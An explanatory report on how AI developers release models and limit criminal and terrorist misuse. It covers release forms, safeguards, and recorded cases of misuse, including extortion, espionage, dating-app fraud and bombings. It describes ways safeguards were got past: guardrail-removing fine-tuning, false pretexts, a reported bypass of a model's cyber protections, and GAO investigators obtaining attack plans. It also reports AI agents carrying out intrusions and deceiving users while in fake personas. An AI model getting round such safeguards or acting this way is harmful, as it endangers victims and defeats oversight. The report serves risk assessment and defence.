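# Releasing capable AI models securely: how developers limit criminal and terrorist misuse

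## How AI models are released and where misuse enters

The developer of a capable AI model must decide who may use it, in what form, and with what protections. Most people want help with ordinary tasks such as writing code, translating a letter or understanding a medical result. A small number want help committing fraud, breaking into computer networks or planning an attack. The skills needed for ordinary and harmful tasks overlap heavily, so a developer can seldom leave the harmful skills out altogether. It can control access, train the model to refuse some requests, and watch for abuse, but how much of this it can do depends mostly on whose computers the model runs on.

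### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model answers well. The trained weights then determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

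A hosted model is available only through a service, which people use by typing into a web page or connecting their own software. The weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud company working with it. The operator can see users' requests, change the model or its filters, and withdraw access from one customer or all of them.

All three powers were used in June 2026. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of its protections against use in cyberattacks. The US government learned of this and on June 12 ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched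 the model off for everyone. It then trained a new filter which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted its controls, as Fortune (2026) also reported, and the model came back on July 1.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. If Anthropic had published its model's weights on June 9, nobody could have recalled them on June 12. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button". The developer can take down its own download page, but existing copies will still work. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, considers a takedown worthwhile because it slows the spread.

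People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still repurpose it, which matters more for misuse.

### Four forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from systems that nobody outside the company can access to systems whose every component is public. Four forms of release are enough for thinking about criminal misuse.

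| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | What it can change later | Can it recall the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | All use, if it keeps records | Everything | Yes |
| Vetted access | People or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked | Requests and answers, tied to a known customer | The model, the filters and the customer list | Yes |
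| General hosted access | Anyone who opens an account | Requests and answers, tied to an account that may be in a false name | The model, the filters and the terms of use | Yes |
| Published weights | Anyone who can download and run the file | Little beyond download counts | Future versions only | No |

A developer can release one model in two forms, with different protections for different users. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and, on the same day, released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer protections and gives the partners abilities that Anthropic considered too attractive to attackers for general sale.

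Vetting works much better when the weights stay on the developer's servers. A developer can also let vetted people download the weights, but Solaiman judged this unreliable as a technical control, because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor it. Vetting still creates some barrier in this case. Even when a model is only used internally, someone may steal the weights.

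The options further down the table leave the developer with less control but benefit outsiders. Independent researchers can examine published weights closely, and businesses can run the model on their own machines, so people still disagree about whether publishing weights is wise.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

GPT-2 was an early release that shaped how developers think about releasing models. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 as a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the worries: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI released a small version first and larger ones over the following nine months, while outside partners tested the largest. This approach, called staged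 release, is more a timetable than a separate form of release, and it is useful because the developer can stop partway. OpenAI said in August that evidence of malicious use, or a partner's findings, could change its plan for the last stage.

By November 2019, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2 and published the full model's weights. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Partners at Cornell University had found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to go ahead. The nine-month delay allowed time for real tests, but the lack of strong evidence of misuse in that period is weak evidence about far more capable models.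 OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output grew more reliable.

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers could apply for the weights case by case, under a noncommercial licence that Meta said would help prevent misuse. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was now in the worst possible position, because the model was still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

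That June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive. In their U.S. Senate letter (2023), they acknowledged that open models help research and competition, but asked how Meta had vetted researchers, what risk assessment it had done, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA as a hosted service. The last question was the most pointed, because Meta had checked who received the file but could not control what they did with it.

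### The companies in between

Open-weight models usually reach users through a model repository, a website that stores and distributes the files. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, as Özcan and colleagues note. A repository's operator can ask people to identify themselves before downloading a model, and can remove files. Hugging Face took down copies of LLaMA at Meta's request in March 2023, but this did not affect the copies on file-sharing networks.

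Inference providers are companies that run models, often open-weight ones, for paying customers. They matter more as the models grow. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), which makes it far too big for a home computer. Most people who want to use a model of that size must rent it from a provider. The provider has customer accounts and can keep records, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

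Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell access to Anthropic's hosted models through their cloud services. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had to restore it on those services separately from its own platform. Other firms build hosted models into their own products, such as customer-service chatbots. The developer may then see requests from one business account without knowing which person sent each one. Unless the contracts specify who checks customers and who investigates abuse, each company can assume that another is doing it.

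### One request, two routes

Suppose someone wants to cheat elderly people by posing as a son in trouble. He has a list of names with some family details and wants four hundred personalized messages asking for money. In a letter, two U.S. senators gave one message of this kind as an example and said that ChatGPT refused to write it but LLaMA wrote it.

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the other means available. This man could write the messages himself, so his uplift is mainly speed, and perhaps fluency in a language he writes badly. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, search engines and tools already allow. Uplift can be large even when marginal risk is small. If an older model that anyone can download writes the same messages just as well, he gains a lot over writing by hand, but the new release adds almost nothing. Anthropic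 argued along these lines about Fable 5. In its tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison is the right one. The baseline also keeps changing. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

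The request is also dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or work serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A bank training its staff to recognise this fraud needs realistic examples of it, and no one can tell from the wording of one message who is asking.

With a hosted service, the developer's first chance to limit misuse comes before launch, when it can test how the model responds to requests for help with fraud. Without that testing, it has to guess where later protections should go. The next chance comes when someone planning fraud opens an account. Checking their identity or payment details makes a later ban harder to evade. Without a check, they can return under another name within minutes.

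A scammer might ask a model to write a message begging a parent for money. A classifier, a separate program that labels requests or answers as harmful or acceptable, can block the request before the model responds. Fable 5's service passes blocked requests to an older model. If no classifier blocks the request, the model's guardrails, meaning its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, may still stop it. The scammer may claim to be writing a training course, which the model can't verify. If the model accepts the claim and writes the message, a classifier that checks answers can still catch it, because the message looks the same whatever excuse came before it. A service that relies on guardrails alone has no further protection once the model accepts a false claim.

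The fraudster may well get a message or two past these safeguards, but he will find it hard to disguise a pattern of four hundred pleas, each in the name of a different son, all from one account. An operator that reviews activity over time can notice this, close the account, keep the evidence and adjust its classifiers. Without that review, the operator will hear about the fraud from the police, if at all, and the same excuse will keep working for other customers.

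The term "safeguards" covers guardrails, filters, user checks, monitoring and bans. Developers combine them because each one fails fairly often. The *International AI Safety Report* describes tests in which skilled attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. But tighter safeguards block more harmless requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, knowing that this would annoy legitimate users.

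When a developer releases a model for download, it must take nearly all its precautions against misuse before publication, because later versions won't fix the copies people already have. It can test what the model would do for someone who has removed its guardrails, remove dangerous material from the training data, or decide not to publish. The UK AI Security Institute, with academic and non-profit partners, found that removing such material resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. This method suits specialist knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen. It would do little to prevent fraud, because a model that can write a warm letter to a parent can also write a fraudulent one.

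A criminal who downloads a model from a repository may have to accept a licence that forbids fraud, but he can accept it without intending to comply. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms are enforceable, and cite reports that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

The model is now on his own machine. Its guardrails are part of the weights, so it may refuse him at first. But guardrail removal, changing the weights so that the model no longer refuses, is cheap and well known, and other people share copies they have already altered. If the developer supplied a separate filter, he can leave it switched off. The filter is still worth supplying because it helps honest businesses that build on the model and may stop a careless or unskilled user. The developer has no account to close and no record of the four hundred messages.

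A criminal whose computer is too weak to run the model will have to rent it from an inference provider. The provider can then apply most of the protections of a hosted service: account checks, classifiers and reviews of usage patterns. But these protections now depend on a company that did not train the model and may never have tested it for misuse. If the provider neglects them, the criminal can use the model unsupervised, as conveniently as any hosted service.

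If the fraud is discovered, the developer can withdraw the download and publish a safer version, but the fraudster's copy will still work as well as before. Stopping him then depends on others who have no connection to the model, such as a phone company that blocks his messages or a bank that holds a suspicious transfer.

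## Assessing criminal misuse from recorded cases

To protect a model well, a developer needs to know how criminals already use models, but no single organisation has the full record. Suppose a man uses a hosted model to write four hundred scam messages to parents. The model's developer can read his requests but will probably never learn which parents paid. The police hear from victims who complain, and few of them could know whether software wrote the message. A security firm might find his fake payment page, but nothing on it would show which model he used.

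### What each record leaves out

Developers often see a crime while the offender is still preparing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish accounts of operations they have shut down. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks in under two years (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Developers usually can't see what happens after the text or code leaves their service. They also see only how their own models are used, and offenders may use different models for different stages of the work.

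Police records begin with victims and losses, so they miss people who are too embarrassed to complain or never notice the theft. Investigators also struggle to get evidence. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes encrypted messaging that hides suspects and service providers that have often deleted the relevant data by the time police ask for it.

By examining breached networks and malware (malicious software), security firms can establish what a program does and where it has spread, but seldom how its author wrote it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who used Claude to write malware. Within two hours, samples were uploaded from Russia, Britain and Ukraine to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. Anthropic knew how the developer had made the program, and the uploads gave a first hint of where it had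 gone.

An assessor can take one case at a time and list its steps, from choosing a victim to collecting the money. For each step, the assessor can record whether a person or the model did it, who observed it, and whether anyone else confirmed it. Press coverage rarely counts as confirmation. For example, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* takes its figures from Anthropic. A victim's disclosure or a security firm's separate investigation would count for much more.

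### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show which kinds of misuse are common. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, written for Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to find out by analysing 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample was not random, because they included only banned accounts with enough detail to compare against ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods run by the American non-profit MITRE. Someone who asked for one malicious script and then left would probably not have been included.

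Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used the model to help develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already breached. Most used the model to prepare attacks, and far fewer used it inside a victim's systems. The percentages cover only accounts banned by one company, so they do not show how common these uses are among criminal hackers in general.

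The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of harmful intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection, and other intelligence about the person |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the requested harm, and how much the interface allows the user to automate |
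| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Someone who had written working malware but had no known victim could still score up to 70, which would bring the account to investigators' attention before an attack. The score ranks cases by how worrying they are, but it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

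The 54 accounts that used the model for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. The number of techniques a person used was a much weaker one. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, so a security team would have trouble telling the two groups apart by the range of their methods.

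The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations. They also cite a shift in what people asked for, with searching for user accounts inside a victim's network up by 8.9% and phishing down by 8.6%. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

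Better detection could explain much of it. In August 2025, about halfway through the study period, Anthropic said it was developing a classifier for the kind of break-in and extortion it had just uncovered. It improved its hacking classifiers again after discovering an espionage campaign that September. Tools designed to find serious intrusions will find more of them even if the true number stays the same, and will make the mix of recorded requests look more serious.

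The score could also have drifted. Its vulnerability part depends on how much the model can help, so a more capable model might raise the score of a criminal whose request hasn't changed. The cut-off for medium risk also falls near the middle of the group, so a modest increase in scores can move many accounts across it. The trend may well be real, but the jump from 33% to 56% is a poor measure of its size. Anthropic could test the trend better by running the same set of detectors over activity from both halves of the year.

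### From one extortionist to ShinyHunters

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and extort victims by threatening to publish it. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands as well as suggest them. According to Anthropic, the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

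Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, and helped the criminal move through networks during live break-ins. It disguised malicious programs so security software would miss them. It then sorted the stolen files, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

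The criminal set the goal and gave Claude standing instructions about preferred methods. It is less clear what else the criminal did, because Anthropic has described the case in two ways. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reported. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the humans in the earlier case as "very much in the loop". The descriptions could both be accurate if Claude worked on every stage while a person directed it. Klein's remark alone would probably lead a reader to overestimate how independently Claude acted.

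Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Its members chose the targets and wrote software that coordinated several copies of Claude Code, which did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People approved the main steps: moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen passwords, and deciding what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

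Claude was unreliable at breaking into computer systems. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time it saved them.

Criminals could copy most of this without a government's resources. The group relied mainly on free security-testing tools and built its own software to coordinate them. Anthropic predicted in November 2025 that the methods would spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports the same approach among every class of attacker the company investigated. Some had built their own coordinating software, and others had downloaded public frameworks that do much the same thing. One Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously broken into hotel booking platforms, used a public framework and later attacked about thirty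 AI companies in four days.

The August extortionist was already using a coding agent before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, so other criminals may have worked out the method for themselves rather than learning it from the spies. Either way, a developer that sees a state-backed group using a new technique should probably plan for ordinary criminals to be using it within a year.

The September 2026 report also covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding payment not to leak it. One affiliate collected 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys left in the code. Another broke into a software company, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 organisations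 in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work, according to Anthropic. In a separate break-in, an attacker used one stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

People still made the decisions that mattered most to them. They chose targets, reviewed what the agents had found, and decided how to make money from it. They sold stolen data and demanded ransoms, and after stealing more than a terabyte from one victim, they posted the data on a public website to pressure the victim. They often gave the model only a general goal, such as finding valuable data with a stolen password, and may not have understood the network they were stealing from. Some attacks used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

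Uplift is hard to measure in a case like this, because criminals were stealing customer databases and extorting their owners before they had AI agents. Anthropic found that none of the attacks in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The main change seems to be that one person can now handle dozens of victims at once. Uplift is easier to see in another case from August 2025. A seller based in Britain offered ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have built it without Claude.

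Several of the worst breaches in the September 2026 report came from operations in which a person directed every step. An assessor should therefore record harm to victims separately from how much the model did unaided, because the most automated attacks are not always the most dangerous.

### Scams and fraud

Fraud usually takes less technical skill than hacking but a lot of conversation, which models are well suited to. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. Its members used the model to write and translate messages, create false identities, and produce images of forged passports and legal notices. They ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and also posed as police officers demanding fines.

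Staff in the network also used ChatGPT for office work, such as recording employees' debts and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so some of the people sending the messages may have been trafficking victims. OpenAI estimated from the conversations that the scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The scammers mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and does not know the total losses. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, where the network had contacted some of its targets.

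A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps, chatting with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users had to buy coins to keep matching and chatting.

The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to join live video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude could not do. Their involvement made the apps seem genuine. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to send, and a third model made profile pictures. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing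 app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic did not say how much money users lost.

Scammers have to reach people as well as write messages to them. In one dating scam described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), targeted social media advertisements appear to have been a key source of engagement. A count of AI-written messages would therefore be a poor guide to how many people a scam harmed.

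Police figures give a better sense of total losses. Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and expects AI to increase its speed and scale. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received more than 22,000 of them, with losses of $893 million (iTnews, *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*). Complaints of all kinds numbered 1,008,597, with losses of almost $21 billion (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*). AI-related complaints therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses.

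These shares are probably too low. A complaint enters the AI count only if it refers to AI, and a victim fooled by a good AI-written message has no reason to mention AI. The FBI said its count could be too low. However, a complaint that mentions AI does not show that the fraud would have failed without it.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The type of fraud, rather than the use of AI, probably explains much of the gap. Investment scams made up about 71% of AI-related losses but only about 41% of all losses. They were the costliest crime overall, at $8.6 billion, according to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. To learn how much AI adds to losses, the FBI would need to compare investment scams that used it with similar ones that did not.

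### Selective disclosure and downloaded models

Developers decide which cases the public hears about. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel ones. Such a collection helps show what criminals can do, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they do it. It will tend to omit routine fraud, which may well harm more people. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish cases that make their models look powerful and their investigators effective. This is a reason to look for outside evidence, though it does not mean the cases are false.

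Some reports are easier to check than others. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign gives no network addresses, file names or other technical traces that outsiders could look for in their own systems. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists web domains and network addresses for several operations, including the dating apps, so other companies can check parts of the account against their own records.

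Developers cannot see most use of downloaded models, so even a developer that published everything it knew would leave that use out. It may learn of some of it when someone also uses its hosted service, as happened in one government case. A consultant used Claude to help build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped Claude from helping with further development but did not affect the system already in use.

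This blind spot makes it risky to compare hosted and open-weight models by counting published cases. Hosted models will dominate any such list because their operators can see misuse and report it. The list would look much the same whether criminals used downloaded models rarely or every day. Until police and security firms routinely record which models they find on suspects' computers, assessors should describe the rate of misuse of downloaded models as unknown, not low.

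## Assessing terrorist misuse when cases are few

Terrorists attack far less often than criminals commit fraud, so assessors have only a few dozen known cases of AI-assisted plots and attacks to work with. One very bad attack could do more harm than all of those cases combined. Waiting for a longer record is unsafe, so developers have to assess the risk now, without treating every frightening scenario as likely.

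Expected harm is easier to assess when split into three parts: how many attacks people attempt, how often they succeed, and how much harm each success does. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses this split to study how conflicts not between great powers might affect catastrophic terrorism. The split also suits AI misuse, because different uses of a model affect different parts. Propaganda and recruitment might increase the number of attempts. Help with planning might let more of them succeed, and help towards a chemical or biological weapon might make a rare success far deadlier.

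Some invented numbers show why the last part is so hard to estimate. Suppose a country has ten attempted attacks a year, two succeed, and each success kills three people, for six expected deaths. If chatbots raise the success rate from 20% to 25%, expected deaths rise to 7.5. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people would add ten more, while a one-in-ten-thousand chance would add only one. Past experience is little help in telling which chance is right, because the probability of twenty years without such an attack is about 98% in the first case and 99.8% in the second.

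In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They want analysts to write out and refine catastrophic scenarios systematically, because nobody can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of. The danger is that a vivid scenario starts to feel likely. Assessors can limit this effect by asking where attackers have failed before and whether a model would help with that step.

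### Propaganda and recruitment

Propaganda is the easiest terrorist use of AI to confirm, because terrorists publish it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, collects examples. The Islamic State's Khorasan branch made deepfake news bulletins after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, and it has reportedly run AI courses for its propagandists since 2023. A group affiliated with al-Qaeda has reportedly offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI and a guide to using chatbots to radicalise potential recruits. AI models also make translation cheap, which helps movements that seek followers in many countries.

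It is much harder to show that AI-generated content produces more terrorists. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, point out that people filter what they read through their existing beliefs and relationships, and ignore most of it. They found no evidence yet of terrorists using AI to aim tailored messages at susceptible individuals. Everyone else can now produce more content too, so terrorists face more competition for attention. Some followers may also distrust religious guidance from a machine. The number of AI-made videos is therefore a poor guide to the number of attempted attacks. Interviewing convicted attackers about what influenced them would be more useful, though the attackers might not know which material was AI-made.

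A chatbot can also encourage someone directly. The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation lists "chatbot radicalisation" separately from propaganda. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he treated as his girlfriend. United with Israel quotes one of its replies as "Yes, you can do it." A court later convicted Chail of treason.

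Chail needed no technical help to carry a crossbow, so the chatbot's main contribution was probably encouragement. Nobody can know whether he would have gone ahead without it. Adam Hadley, who directs the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, thinks such encouragement deserves much more attention, because many small nudges over a long conversation can add up. A developer that screens only for weapons instructions would miss these nudges.

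### Planning, and what "linked" means

Tech Against Terrorism tracks incidents in which AI served as an "operational assistant". By July 2026 it had listed more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to a summary by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress.

The word "linked" could cover several situations. An attacker might have asked a chatbot about tactics and ignored the answer, or followed advice that a search engine could have provided just as well. The answer might also have made the attack possible or deadlier. The chatbot's help would have caused deaths only in the last case. The 70 deaths are therefore best read as the total from attacks with some connection to AI, not as an estimate of how many people would have lived without it.

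The tracker covers "mass violence" as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so it may include attacks with no political aim. In April 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had advised the alleged gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Bond, 2026, *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*). A shooting like that fits the tracker's wording whether or not it was terrorism. United with Israel describes a study that includes a January 2025 California fire, which killed 12 people, because the man accused of starting it allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. If the tracker includes this disputed case, the fire accounts for about a sixth of the deaths it counts.

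Some alleged plots may turn out not to have been real. French authorities charged a man in 2026 with planning to attack the Louvre after he had allegedly used ChatGPT. He denied it and said he had been curious, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Assessors should record accusations and convictions separately.

The number of cases is rising, and Broekaert and Webber (2025) treat 2025 as a turning point in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*. Some increase was bound to happen as more people used chatbots, and police have also learned to look for chat records on suspects' devices. But cases often become public months after the conduct, and most use of downloaded models probably goes unrecorded. The count may therefore overstate or understate the threat, and is too uncertain to measure it.

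### What the chatbot added in two bombings

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. Las Vegas police later said that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and where to buy what he needed. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him warnings and information that was already public on the internet.

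Livelsberger had years of military training, and the truck carried fireworks and fuel that he could buy legally. ChatGPT probably saved him some searching, but the uplift would have been small unless the chat records show that an answer solved a problem he was stuck on. Whether this was terrorism is also debatable, because the FBI said the case appeared to be a suicide.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May is a clearer case of terrorism. The explosion killed Guy Bartkus and injured four other people. Federal prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with helping him. According to their complaint, Bartkus had asked an AI chat program about making powerful explosions a few days before Park came to stay with him. The complaint also alleges that Park shipped him about 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives, and that the two men experimented in Bartkus's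 garage. Park died in custody before these claims could be tested at trial.

Bartkus may have learned something from the chatbot, but he still needed a large amount of material, a place to experiment and, apparently, a willing friend. Getting these gave other people more chances to notice him. A chemical seller who reported a suspicious order could have stopped this attack more reliably than a better-trained chatbot.

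Other court records make uplift harder to rule out. Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect in the November 2025 Delhi bombing learned about making a device from both YouTube and ChatGPT, as Byman and Subrahmanian note. To tell how much each contributed, investigators would need to compare what he watched and read with what he built. In Israel, prosecutors charged a 16-year-old with bursting into a police station in Tira to attack officers after consulting ChatGPT, according to reports in the AI Incident Database. A boy that age has less experience than a soldier, so the same answer might help him more.

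Tests can reveal what help an attacker could get from AI models, even when court records cannot show what changed his plans. In spring 2026, investigators for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as malicious users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026) reports that all four produced feasible attack plans, each in under 12 hours. Two plans involved car bombs meant to kill many people, and two involved attacks on the electrical grid. The services' safeguards reacted, in some cases by suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them.

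The GAO's investigators concluded that the models had assembled existing information in hours, when the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The time saved matters because a would-be attacker may lose interest during those weeks, or a relative may notice what he is doing. But the investigators went no further than a plan. An attacker would still have to get the materials and carry out the plan, and many fail at that stage because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics.

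### Boko Haram

The most detailed account of AI use by an established group comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions, who described using several well-known chatbots to plan attacks, fix weapons and help design explosive devices (HSToday, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*). Juelich told AFP that the factions had "institutionalised" AI, with dedicated units and training for members (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that, according to former members, the group first used AI years ago.

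The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter as saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If he is right, AI's benefit to terrorists goes beyond any single device, because a bomb-maker who survives can build more bombs and train others.

The interviews were with 27 people who had left the groups, and some may have misremembered or exaggerated. Chat logs from the companies involved would be much better evidence of how often the models helped. Still, the interviews are hard to reconcile with the view that jihadists are slow to adopt AI and use it almost entirely for propaganda.

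Most of the reported use involved conventional weapons, though some former members showed interest in mass-casualty ones. Juelich argues that developers who focus on chemical and biological scenarios overlook what terrorists are already doing. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) similarly urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire terrorism experts.

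### Mass-casualty weapons

Terrorists have wanted chemical, biological and radiological weapons for decades and mostly failed to get them. Glazzard and colleagues note that al-Qaeda spent heavily on research into these weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. They argue that such attacks are rare largely because the weapons are hard to make and deploy. Byman and Subrahmanian list laboratory equipment, materials, safety and tacit knowledge (skills people learn by doing rather than by reading) as separate obstacles.

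A model could lower some of these barriers more than others. Recent assessments cited in the CSIS brief suggest that advanced models increasingly outperform trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures. Such help might replace some of the experience al-Qaeda lacked, but it would not supply a laboratory or controlled materials. Al-Qaeda's failures therefore help identify the hard steps, but they are weak evidence of what a future group could do with a capable model.

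Motive is another barrier. Most terrorist groups have supporters they do not want to poison or infect, and they usually want political results. Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about cults and people who want society to collapse. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the will and a staff of scientists and engineers, but still achieved only limited success with its weapons. Few would-be mass murderers can recruit such a staff, so a model that partly replaced one would help those held back by a lack of skill.

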